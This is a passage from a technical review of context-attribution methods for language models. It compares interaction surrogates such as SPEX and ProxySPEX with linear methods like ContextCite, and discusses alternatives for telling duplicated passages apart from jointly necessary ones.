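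ProxySHAP also chooses its masks differently. It first picks the number of sources to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks the sources. This produces more decisive masks for large groups, because a mask keeps all of $k$ given sources with probability $1/(k+1)$ and removes all of them with the same probability. For a group of five, that is 1/6 instead of the 1/32 that fair-coin masks give. The scheme favours both duplicates and jointly necessary passages, whereas a single keep rate can favour only one of them. Thies and colleagues did not compare it with fair-coin masks, so its benefit for context attribution is untested.

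The simplest alternative to trees is a linear regression that includes a term for each interaction up to a chosen order. In a comparison with trees, it was competitive and sometimes more accurate, but it becomes impractical with many sources or high orders. For a typical search result of ten or twenty passages, an experimenter interested in pairs may not need trees.

For large inputs, automatic tuning tended to choose about 2,000 shallow trees, and Thies and colleagues recommend a depth of three. Trees of that depth can only capture interactions among up to three sources, so they can't fully describe a fact with five copies.

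ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but most of these were tabular, and the language tests used film reviews with only 14 inputs. ProxySHAP is clearly better at reading interactions from trees, but these results don't establish whether it finds more of the interactions between retrieved passages.

### Kernels, gradients and adaptive masks

Other recent methods solve part of the problem but do not list the interactions. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) uses kernel regression, which predicts the value for a new mask from the values for similar masks. On a coin-flip reasoning task with examples in the prompt, its LDS was 25% higher than that of linear surrogates. However, the kernel model does not show which items interact, so scoring individual items requires querying it on many random subsets.

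Liaw and colleagues use gradients to estimate all leave-one-out scores, and the number of model evaluations needed does not depend on the prompt's length. Their method gradually reduces the attention to a source instead of deleting it, so it needs access to the model's internal calculations. It also assumes that the higher-order terms in the model's response to this reduction shrink quickly. It combines those terms into one score per source, so it cannot separate an interaction from the sources' individual effects.

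SPEX, ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP all choose their masks before taking any measurements. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both suggest future work on adaptive masking, which would use early measurements to choose later masks. CAMAB already adapts its masks, but its surrogate is linear.

Adaptive masks could help most with large groups. Suppose an answer needs five passages and a first batch of masks shows that one of them, A, matters. The values vary only among the masks that keep A, so the next batch can always keep it. This doubles the share of decisive masks from 1/32 to 1/16. With five duplicates, the values vary only among the masks that remove A, so the next batch can always remove it. Each further passage found would double the share again. However, the batches have to run one after another, while SPEX and ProxySPEX can run all their masks at once.

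## How much do interaction surrogates gain, and what do they cost?

SPEX and ProxySPEX predict a model's behaviour on masked prompts better than linear surrogates do, but they need many more model calls. The gain varies a lot with the task and the number of sources.

### How much better SPEX predicts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT, a small classifier, predicted the sentiment of 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP, a benchmark whose questions require counting, adding or sorting facts from a paragraph. The sources were sentences for HotpotQA and single words for the other two tasks. The researchers measured each surrogate's $R^2$ on 10,000 random test masks per input.

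The table shows the average $R^2$ for a selection of input sizes. "Linear" is the better of two linear fits. "Listed interactions" is the best regression that included every interaction up to some order, where such a regression was feasible.

| Task | Sources | Linear | Listed interactions | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) | 0.67 |
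| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) | 0.58 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| Sentiment (words) | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 1.00 |
| | 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |

For inputs with at least 64 sources, SPEX raises $R^2$ by 0.04 to 0.24 over the linear fit. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, the gain is 0.10, or 19% of the linear score. Kang and colleagues summarize the gain on large inputs as up to 20%.

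The gain on HotpotQA is largest for the shortest contexts. With 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX raises $R^2$ from 0.38 to 0.87, and pairs alone raise it to 0.63. But SPEX is mostly unnecessary at this length, because up to 14 sentences allow at most 16,384 masks, fewer than the 21,504 in SPEX's design. An experimenter could therefore measure every mask and calculate the coefficients exactly. Between 16 and 63 sentences, a regression on listed pairs or triples does slightly better than SPEX. SPEX has no competitor among the interaction methods only on the longest contexts, where the listed interactions become too numerous to fit.

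SPEX also leaves much of the variance unexplained. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, the linear fit missed 47% of the variance, and SPEX recovered about a fifth of that. For reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX recovered about three-fifths of what the linear fit missed. The linear fits had tens of thousands of masks to estimate at most a few thousand weights, and at most 127 on HotpotQA, so interactions account for almost all of the variance they missed on HotpotQA.

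Each row averages only about 20 to 25 inputs, and the uneven results on DROP suggest that the choice of inputs matters. The differences of 0.02 to 0.05 between SPEX and the listed interactions are therefore too small to rank the two.

### Finding the sources that matter

A second test measures how well a surrogate finds the $r$ sources whose removal changes the output most. Each surrogate picks the set it predicts will have the largest effect, and the score is the actual change in the output when that set is removed, as a share of the output's value with the full prompt.

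A linear surrogate picks the sources with the largest weights, which can be a poor choice when passages repeat each other. Suppose passages A and B are duplicates that together add 1 to the value function, and an unrelated passage C adds 0.6. The linear weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the two largest belong to C and one duplicate. Removing those two passages lowers the value by only 0.6, because the other duplicate remains. A surrogate that includes the interaction picks both duplicates, and removing them lowers the value by 1.

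For inputs with 32 to 63 sources, SPEX beat every other method on HotpotQA and DROP and was competitive with pairwise methods on sentiment. On longer inputs, it beat all the linear methods. These results agree with the duplicates example, but Kang and colleagues did not check whether repeated facts caused the difference.

They also compared the interactions with HotpotQA's human annotations. For each of a method's ten strongest interactions, they calculated the share of its sentences that annotators had marked, then averaged the ten shares:

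$$\text{Recovery@}10=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{|S^*\cap S_i|}{|S_i|}$$

where $S^*$ is the set of marked sentences and $S_i$ is the $i$-th strongest interaction. SPEX scored higher than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap with interactions of up to three sentences, at every number of masks tested. It also came close to its best score with relatively few masks.

This score measures how few irrelevant sentences appear in the interactions, not whether the method found the right combination. A single marked sentence scores 1, and so does a pair that omits a third necessary sentence. The maximum score for a list also varies by question. If annotators marked only two sentences, those sentences can form only three different sets, so a list of ten different sets cannot score 1.

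One published example gives more direct evidence that SPEX can find a correct combination. Annotators had marked three sentences in a context of 128, and SPEX's strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly those three. With 341,376 possible triples, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is only one example, and Kang and colleagues do not say how often SPEX finds the whole marked set.

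### The gains from ProxySPEX

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs from the same three tasks and on image captioning, where the sources were caption words and image patches. They used 20 film reviews and 50 examples from each of the other tasks. The HotpotQA contexts had 64 to 128 sentences.

Each method used the same number of masks, which ranged from $2d\log_2 d$ to $8d\log_2 d$ for $d$ sources. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO on 1,000 test masks per input. The advantage grew with the number of masks, because ProxySPEX kept improving while LASSO levelled off.

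The $R^2$ of a linear fit levels off as masks are added because more masks make the weights more precise but cannot add the missing interaction terms. Suppose the best possible linear fit for 100 sources has an $R^2$ of 0.53, as on the longest HotpotQA contexts. If the interactions act roughly like noise, an ordinary least-squares fit to 1,330 masks would have an $R^2$ of about 0.49, and four times as many masks would raise it only to 0.52.

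In Butler and colleagues' tests on sentiment and image captioning, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. The saving may differ for retrieved passages. For reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX needed roughly 200 coefficients, which can be fewer than the number of weights in a linear surrogate.

ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for sentiment and five times as fast for captioning, a smaller saving than in model calls. It spends longer than SPEX on its own calculations because it has to fit and tune the trees. This overhead matters less when each model call is slow, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold for a large language model.

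In the removal test, removing the sources found with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those found with LASSO. Butler and colleagues chose the sources by converting the Fourier coefficients to AND terms and solving an integer program, an optimization in which each source is either kept or removed. Because the surrogate has few terms, this took negligible time compared with running the model and fitting the trees.

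### The cost for 100 sources

The next table compares the number of model calls for a context of 100 sentences. The last column counts only the context tokens the model reads, at an assumed 25 tokens per sentence.

| Method | Model calls | Context tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32–256 | 40,000–320,000 |
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 250,000 |
| ProxySPEX, tested settings | 1,330–5,320 | 1.7–6.7 million |
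| SPEX, smallest tested setting | 1,968 | 2.5 million |
| SPEX, main setting | 31,488 | 39 million |

At its main setting, SPEX needs nearly 1,000 times as many calls as ContextCite does with 32 masks. The tested version of ProxySPEX that uses the fewest calls still needs about 40 times as many as ContextCite.

Recent comparisons still use linear surrogates with few masks per question. *Jevidence* (2026) trains one attribution model in advance for use on many questions and compares it with ContextCite at 128 masks and with LIME and Kernel SHAP at 32 each.

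All the calls for SPEX or ProxySPEX can run in parallel, so an investigator with enough hardware may not have to wait long, but every call still costs money. Thousands of calls may be reasonable for investigating one harmful answer, but they are hard to justify for every answer in a chat service.

With few calls, a linear fit can also be more accurate. Butler and colleagues found that SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at their larger budgets. Even at the largest budget, SPEX beat LASSO in the removal test only on sentiment. Kang and colleagues had earlier found that SPEX often beat linear fits even at its smallest setting. The two papers used different sets of inputs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

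A likely reason SPEX struggles with few calls is that too many coefficients fall into the same bins. At its smallest setting, each grouping has only 16 bins. At its main setting, SPEX found an average of 73 coefficients on the longest HotpotQA contexts, and most of those would have to share a bin if there were only 16.

Neither paper tested ProxySPEX with the 32 to 256 calls that ContextCite uses, so the published gains do not show that ProxySPEX would beat a linear fit in that range. Trees fitted to so few masks would have little data for finding interactions among 100 sentences.

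### Comparisons by other researchers

In 2026, other groups compared ProxySPEX with their own methods, though mostly on tasks far from context attribution.

Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to choose which of 96 heads to keep in Llama-3.1-8B. With 5,000 measurements, ProxySPEX chose heads that let the pruned model answer history questions more accurately than the heads LASSO chose. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a method that doesn't model interactions to find the heads that matter most for mathematics in the same model. With 300 measurements, that method performed about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500, although it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96.

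This comparison puts ProxySPEX at a disadvantage because ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the measurements that Butler and colleagues used. It also tests only whether a method can find five important heads, which may not require interactions. Even so, it supports using a linear method when calls are limited and the goal is a short list of important parts.

Thies and colleagues compared their ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX on 200 pairs of images and captions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. ProxySHAP without its error correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX when measured by adding and deleting sources in order of importance. ProxySPEX also took about ten times as long to compute. Both methods used the same number of model calls, so the extra time comes from processing the results.

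Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a five-level standard for judging explanation methods and name SPEX among the methods that struggle to meet some levels. One level requires tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks, but the main tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX cover only four datasets in total. Another calls for blinded expert review with negative controls, such as randomly chosen interactions shown alongside the method's own. Bin Yu co-authored the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

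### Do the gains apply to retrieved passages?

The published experiments provide only limited evidence about retrieved passages. Of the four datasets, only HotpotQA resembles retrieval-augmented generation, and its sources were sentences rather than whole passages. The other three use words or image patches, which may interact more strongly than passages do.

#### Words and sentences

ContextCite's own results suggest that the choice of unit matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran it on 1,000 DROP questions with single words as sources. It matched or beat the baselines, despite having a lower LDS than with sentences. They suggest two explanations for the lower LDS:

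- An answer may depend on many individual words, so the weights are less sparse and the method needs more masks.
- Words may depend on each other much more strongly than sentences do, so a linear surrogate is less faithful.

More masks would help only in the first case. The SPEX experiments provide indirect evidence for the second. Linear fits to DROP had an $R^2$ of only 0.29 to 0.48 with more than 20,000 masks, so a shortage of masks cannot explain most of the error. However, these experiments used a different model and value function from ContextCite's.

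One ContextCite example shows that word scores can be hard to interpret. The model is asked how many points were scored in the third quarter of a football game, and it answers that the quarter was scoreless. The highest word score, 14.1, goes to a word in the phrase about the scoreless third quarter. The second highest, 7.09, goes to a word in a sentence about the scoreless first quarter, which does not contain the answer.

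#### Heavily damaged contexts

The test masks also differ greatly from the full prompt that produced the user's answer. If an answer needs three sentences, only one random mask in eight keeps them all. In a 100-sentence context, a mask keeps 70 or more sentences only about once in 25,000 draws, so a set of 10,000 test masks will usually contain no such mask. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone deletes one or two sentences from the full context. The removal test is more relevant because it starts from the full prompt.

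Some of the measured interactions may also come from the way sentences are masked. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the tokens of removed sentences, but SPEX and ProxySPEX replaced them with a placeholder for unknown words. A prompt with half its sentences replaced by placeholders is unlike most text a model was trained on, and this unusual format may itself affect the model's output.

#### Saturation

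Part of the gain on HotpotQA and DROP may come from the choice of scale. In both papers, the model was told to keep its answers as short as possible, and the value function, according to the appendices, was the log-perplexity of the answer. A short answer can have a probability close to 1, where log-perplexity saturates. In the earlier Rotterdam example, a linear fit on this scale had an $R^2$ of only 0.69, even though the two passages had purely additive effects on the logit.

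Comparing SPEX with a linear surrogate fitted to logits, like ContextCite's, would show how much of the gain remains, but neither paper includes this comparison. This objection applies less to the sentiment results because they use the classifier's raw output score, which, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

#### Models and duplicates

The language models in the main experiments were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models may be able to answer more of the questions from training alone, which would weaken all the effects of the context, or they may combine passages more reliably, which could strengthen the interactions. The published results cannot show which effect is larger.

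Neither paper tests whether the surrogate identifies added copies of a fact as redundant. Mathematically, a surrogate with the right coefficients would distinguish duplicates from jointly necessary passages. However, the average $R^2$ for SPEX and ProxySPEX does not measure how reliably they estimate those coefficients for real passages.

### When the methods fail

SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and ProxySPEX can fail if they are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues warn that if the trees predict poorly, the interactions they contain may not represent the model's reasoning.

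An experimenter can check for poor predictions by testing the surrogate on masks held out from fitting. On HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 127 sentences, even SPEX had an average $R^2$ of only 0.63, which leaves over a third of the variance unexplained. Neither paper gives an $R^2$ threshold for trusting a surrogate's interactions, so users would have to decide for themselves.

### Reading a list of interactions

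Even an accurate list of interactions can be hard to understand. Kang and colleagues say that going through one by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than single scores. Baniecki and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which higher-order effects require more computation and more mental effort from the user. Neither the SPEX nor the ProxySPEX paper reports testing whether readers interpret the interactions correctly.

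The list of coefficients is hard to interpret mainly because one sentence can appear in many terms with different signs, so no single term shows that sentence's role. If five passages all state the same fact, the Fourier expansion needs 32 terms to express what a reader could understand in one sentence. The length of the list is a smaller problem. On the longest HotpotQA contexts, SPEX had an average of 73 coefficients, fewer than one per sentence in most of those contexts.

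The signs can also mislead. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the training images of a classifier and sorted groups of images into "synergistic" and "redundant". For images from the same class as the test image, they treated the most positive Möbius coefficient as the strongest synergy and the most negative as the strongest redundancy. This works for an isolated pair but not for a triple. The Möbius expansion of three exact duplicates is

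$$a+b+c-ab-ac-bc+abc$$

For three copies of a fact, the coefficient of the triple is +1, the same as for three jointly necessary sources. Butler and colleagues' rule would therefore count the three copies as synergistic but each pair of them as redundant. They call the rule a heuristic and point out that it labels one pair of redundant bird images "synergistic" because of strong higher-order interactions.

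Interactions can still suggest useful experiments. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama-3.2-3B chose the correct response, not to pull the lever, only 11.8% of the time.

SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". The negative scores were surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This confirmed that the sentence as a whole lowered accuracy, but it did not test the three-word interaction separately.

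## What can be reported instead of one score per passage?

Surrogates with interactions can separate duplicated passages from jointly needed ones, but they take thousands of model calls and their coefficients are hard to interpret. Some outputs that need fewer calls make the same distinction, and the museum question can be used to test them. In the duplicate case, passages A and B both state the architect's birthplace. In the joint case, A names the architect and B gives the architect's birthplace. A linear surrogate gives each passage a score of 1/2 in both cases.

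### Masking a passage together with its copies

A simple alternative is to report, for each passage, both the effect of removing it alone and the effect of removing it along with every other copy of its information.

| Passage A | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing A and its copies |
|---|---|---|
| One of two duplicates | 0 | 1 |
| Jointly needed with B | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two numbers separate all three cases, but they do not show whether a needed passage is enough by itself.

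The hard part is finding the copies. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that needs no training:

1. A model that reads images and text looks at the region under test, the question and the answer. It writes down the fact that the region supplies and lists its key strings, which are numbers, names or short phrases exactly as printed.
2. A search program collects other text blocks from pages that contain a key string or rank in the top ten for the fact.
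3. The same model looks at each block and decides whether the block alone states the same fact with the same value.
4. The program masks the original region and every block that the model accepted.

They tested this on the six-page inputs from their masking experiments, using questions that the models had answered correctly and whose fact has known copies. The table gives ranges across three models, with averages in the last two columns. Controls are questions whose fact has no known copy.

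| What the mask covers | Answers still correct | Added blocks that are copies | Control answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold region only | 76–86% | – | – |
| Gold region and detected copies | 32–38% | 61% | 3.3% |
| Gold region and every block with a key string | 8–21% | 27% | 9.5% |
| Every annotated instance | 20–24% | – | – |

Masking the detected copies closed about 78% of the gap in survival between masking only the gold region and masking every annotated instance. Masking the same amount of unrelated text changed survival by less than five percentage points, so the loss of context does not explain the result. The detector was less effective for GPT-6.1 Sol, where survival fell from 94% to 69%, closing about 61% of the gap.

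Masking every block that contains a key string is simpler and removed the answer at least as thoroughly, but it covered three times the area. Masking this broadly can make a passage look like a copy when it isn't. If the architect's name is a key string, a passage that only mentions the architect will look like a duplicate, because removing that passage alone doesn't affect the answer but removing every block with the name removes it.

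The detector still misses many copies. Over whole documents, it found 55% of the pages with copies after a reviewer had corrected the annotations, short of the target of at least 70% that Yuan and colleagues had set. Of the pages it accepted, 68% were right. Masking only requires finding the copies in the prompt, and the detector found one there for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly. If it misses a copy, the model still gives the answer under both masks, and the passage looks irrelevant. The detector also had the reference answer in these tests, while a user would have only the model's answer, which may be wrong.

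Looking for copies by text similarity takes less computation. Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, notes that search systems rely on similarity in wording or meaning because they have no information about which documents lead to a correct answer. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* uses similarity to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. Its method, Cluster Shapley, groups similar documents, calculates a Shapley value for each group as if it were one document, and splits that value evenly within the group.

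The group values are more informative than the final scores. Two duplicates form one group with a value of 1, while two jointly needed passages form two groups with a value of 1/2 each. After each group's value is split among its passages, all four passages score 1/2. However, similarity can group the wrong passages. In the joint case, A and B are about the same architect, so the program might merge them into one group with a value of 1, like duplicates. Checking whether a passage states one particular fact is a stricter test than similarity.

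### Sufficient and necessary sets

Another option is to list minimal sufficient or necessary sets of passages. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and the same goes for a necessary set.

| The answer needs | Linear weights | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2, 1/2 | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
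| A, and also B or C | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | {A, B}, {A, C} | {A}, {B, C} |
| Either A alone, or B and C | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |
| Any two of A, B and C | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

Either list of sets distinguishes all five cases. If adding a passage never destroys the answer, a complete list also predicts the outcome of every mask. In that case, the answer remains exactly when the mask keeps every passage in at least one sufficient set, or equivalently, when it keeps at least one passage from every necessary set.

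The list of minimal necessary sets is especially short when documents repeat facts. Suppose an answer needs two facts, and each appears in five passages. There are 25 minimal sufficient sets, one for each way of choosing a passage for each fact, but only two minimal necessary sets, each containing the five copies of one fact. A reader can see from these two sets that the answer needs one passage from each, while the Möbius expansion of the same function has 961 terms.

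Finding one minimal set takes about one model call per passage. To find a sufficient set, the program starts with the full context and deletes passages one at a time, restoring any whose deletion destroys the answer. To find a necessary set, it starts with the question alone and adds passages one at a time, removing any whose addition produces the answer. The removed passages form the necessary set.

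Each run finds only one set, and which one may depend on the order of the passages. With two duplicates, the search for a sufficient set returns whichever passage the program tries to delete last. Listing every set can take far longer, since an answer that needs any five of ten passages has 252 minimal sufficient sets.

The sets also depend on what counts as preserving the answer. In the Rotterdam example, the probability threshold decided whether one passage was enough. If the model gives the answer without any passages, the empty set is sufficient and no set is necessary. The search can also go wrong when a passage withdraws an earlier claim, because adding that passage can stop the model from giving the answer.

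*Jevidence* comes close to this approach by testing sets that human annotators had marked as evidence. For each of 3,279 questions, one mask deletes all the marked units, such as sentences or table rows, and another keeps only those units. Combined with leave-one-out scores, the results sort the questions into four groups, checked in this order:

- Deleting one marked unit lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05.
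- No single deletion does this, but deleting all the marked units does.
- Deleting all the marked units has less effect than that, yet those units alone preserve the answer with at least half its original probability, and deleting the whole document changes the answer. This suggests that unmarked units also contain the evidence.
- None of these applies. The paper describes these questions as ones the model can answer without the document.

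The jointly needed museum passages would fall into the "one marked unit" group. The duplicates would fall into the "all the marked units" group if annotators had marked both, or the "unmarked evidence" group if they had marked only one. The test therefore separates the two cases, but it groups jointly needed passages with passages that are decisive by themselves. The last group may be broader than its description, because it includes questions where deleting the marked units has little effect but those units alone do not preserve the answer.

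### Degree of responsibility

Some uses require a single number for each passage. One option is the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined in 2004. If a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining six could change it, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

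For passages, let $m$ be the smallest number of other passages that an experimenter has to remove before removing this one destroys the answer. The passage's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

and it is 0 if no such removal exists. Each of $k$ duplicates gets $1/k$, because the other $k-1$ must go first. Each jointly necessary passage gets 1. The score therefore separates the two museum cases without giving duplicates the same zero as irrelevant text.

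Responsibility is also easy to calculate from the necessary sets. If adding a passage never destroys the answer, each passage's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal necessary set that contains it. Without those sets, finding $m$ can require a long search.

But responsibility creates new ties. If the answer needs either A alone or B and C together, all three passages get 1/2, although only A is sufficient by itself. If any two of three passages are enough, each also gets 1/2, the same score as each of two duplicates. The scores also have no fixed total, since $k$ duplicates share a total of 1 while $k$ jointly necessary passages have a total of $k$. A scheme that pays publishers based on these scores would have to rescale them.

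### Crediting each part of the answer

*MaxShapley* accounts for overlap in the value function itself. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set $I$ of sources is

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{i,j}$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is the support that source $i$ gives to key point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that point. A second source for the same point adds value only if it supports the point better than the first.

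The method then calculates exact Shapley values for this function, and the calculation needs only sorting and addition. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two stronger ones share the next 0.3 equally, and the strongest gets the last 0.5. Their credits are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72.

In the museum test, two duplicates that fully support the same points get 1/2 each. In the joint case, if the answer names both the architect and the birthplace, each passage supports one of two equally weighted points, so each again gets 1/2. The table of support scores shows the difference, because the duplicates support the same points and the jointly needed passages support different ones. Publishing that table would therefore be more useful than publishing only the final credits.

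The value function cannot represent joint necessity, however. For a single key point, the second difference between two sources is

$$\max(v_A,v_B)-v_A-v_B=-\min(v_A,v_B)$$

which is never positive. Adding more points with positive weights cannot make it positive. In the joint case, $U$ is 1/2 with either passage and 1 with both, so the function treats the two effects as additive. A reader with only the birthplace passage would supposedly have half the value, but could not connect that birthplace to the museum.

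The paper's appendix describes a more general function in which $t$ sources that cover the same point split a joint value of $g(t)$ equally, so each gets $g(t)/t$. A rising $g$ rewards sources that confirm each other, although the paper warns that this can over-reward copies of the same text. Setting $g(1)=0$ and $g(2)=1$ would represent joint necessity. But $g$ depends only on the number of sources, so two copies would also count as jointly necessary, and each source would still get 1/2.

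*MaxShapley*'s credits also show which sources support the answer, not which ones the model used, because the method never runs the answering model on a shortened prompt. The credits would be the same even if the model had answered from memory.

For that purpose the method is fairly accurate and uses few tokens. On MuSiQue, its top sources matched human relevance labels with a Jaccard index of 0.88, where 1 means the two sets are identical, and it used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. Scoring individual key points also avoids having a language model grade a newly generated answer for every subset of sources. In one comparison, such a grader gave two answers with the same meaning average scores of 0.3 and 1.0.

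### Predicting the evidence

*Jevidence* trains a predictor of evidence for "System One" models, which are language models turned into classifiers that choose among fixed answers without generating text. The predictor is a weighted sum of the attention from the last positions in the prompt to each unit of the document. It is trained to match leave-one-out scores from 44,747 questions, so it needs no human labels. Once trained, it adds 2–7% to the model's response time.

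With Gemma-4-31B as the classifier, the predictor ranked an annotator-marked unit highest in 88.9% of questions, compared with 79.2% for ContextCite with 128 masks and 62.9% for leave-one-out. With Qwen3.6-27B, ContextCite did better than the predictor, 81.2% to 77.9%.

Leave-one-out did much worse than the predictor in three of the four groups of questions. On Gemma-4-31B, the predictor led by 34 to 42 percentage points in those three groups, but by only 4.6 points in the group where deleting a single marked unit had a clear effect. For a version of the same model fine-tuned as a classifier, the lead was 20 to 30 points in the three groups and 1.2 points in the other.

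A predictor can outperform the scores it learned from, probably because it uses the same weights for every question. Questions with one decisive unit train it to recognize the attention patterns that accompany evidence, and a duplicate can show the same pattern even though its own leave-one-out score is near zero.

In the museum test, the predictor would probably rank both passages highly in both cases. That ranking would help a reader find the evidence, but it wouldn't show whether one passage is enough.

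*Jevidence* is also meant to find evidence for the question, whatever answer the model gave. The top unit was a marked one in 90.2% of cases when a small classifier based on Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly, and in 77.6% when it answered wrongly. This is useful for checking an answer, but someone investigating an error may need the passage that misled the model, which can be a different one.

### More accurate estimates of the same scores

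Better estimates do not help if the exact score is uninformative. Liaw and colleagues' fast leave-one-out method needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model evaluations for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. They prove that, under their assumptions, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Their experiment can illustrate why even a perfect estimate would not help with duplicates. The prompt for Llama-3.2-1B contained 12 short news items, and only the seventh said that a new ceramic coating turns blue when heated. Deleting that item lowered the log-probability of the answer far more than deleting any other. If another item had repeated the fact, the exact score of the seventh would probably have been close to zero, like those of the irrelevant items. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* points out that someone who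 discards both duplicates because each scored zero loses all the value they provided.

Faster estimates could still be useful after copy detection. Liaw and colleagues note that their method also works when each unit is a group of tokens. If a program puts all copies of a fact into one group, that group's leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing the fact.

More accurate Shapley values have the same limitation. Randl and colleagues reduce the error of Kernel SHAP by pairing each sampled set of documents with its complement, the set of all the other documents, and averaging over repeated fits. OR and AND are duals, so the value of AND for one set depends only on the value of OR for its complement, which is also in the sample. The pairing therefore gives the two cases identical scores in every sample, even a small one.

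Few tests deliberately include both redundancy and synergy. In the small experiment by Nematov and colleagues on questions about fictional places, the scores could not be used to distinguish complementary documents from duplicates.

### Adding a score for pairs

A score for each pair of passages can show whether the two repeat each other or are needed together, which individual scores leave out. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) does this for search systems, reporting a Shapley value for each system and an index for each pair. The index is positive when the two systems provide redundant information and negative when they provide more together than separately.

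The same format would work for passages. An experimenter could take the five highest-scoring passages and measure the second difference for each pair with all the other passages present. This difference is negative for the duplicates and positive for the passages needed together. The measurement takes 16 model calls: one with the full context, five with one passage removed and ten with two removed.

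These pair scores miss facts with three or more copies. If three passages state the birthplace, removing any two leaves the third, so every pair scores 0. One more call with all five passages removed would reveal this, because the answer would fail even though none of the smaller deletions tested had affected it.
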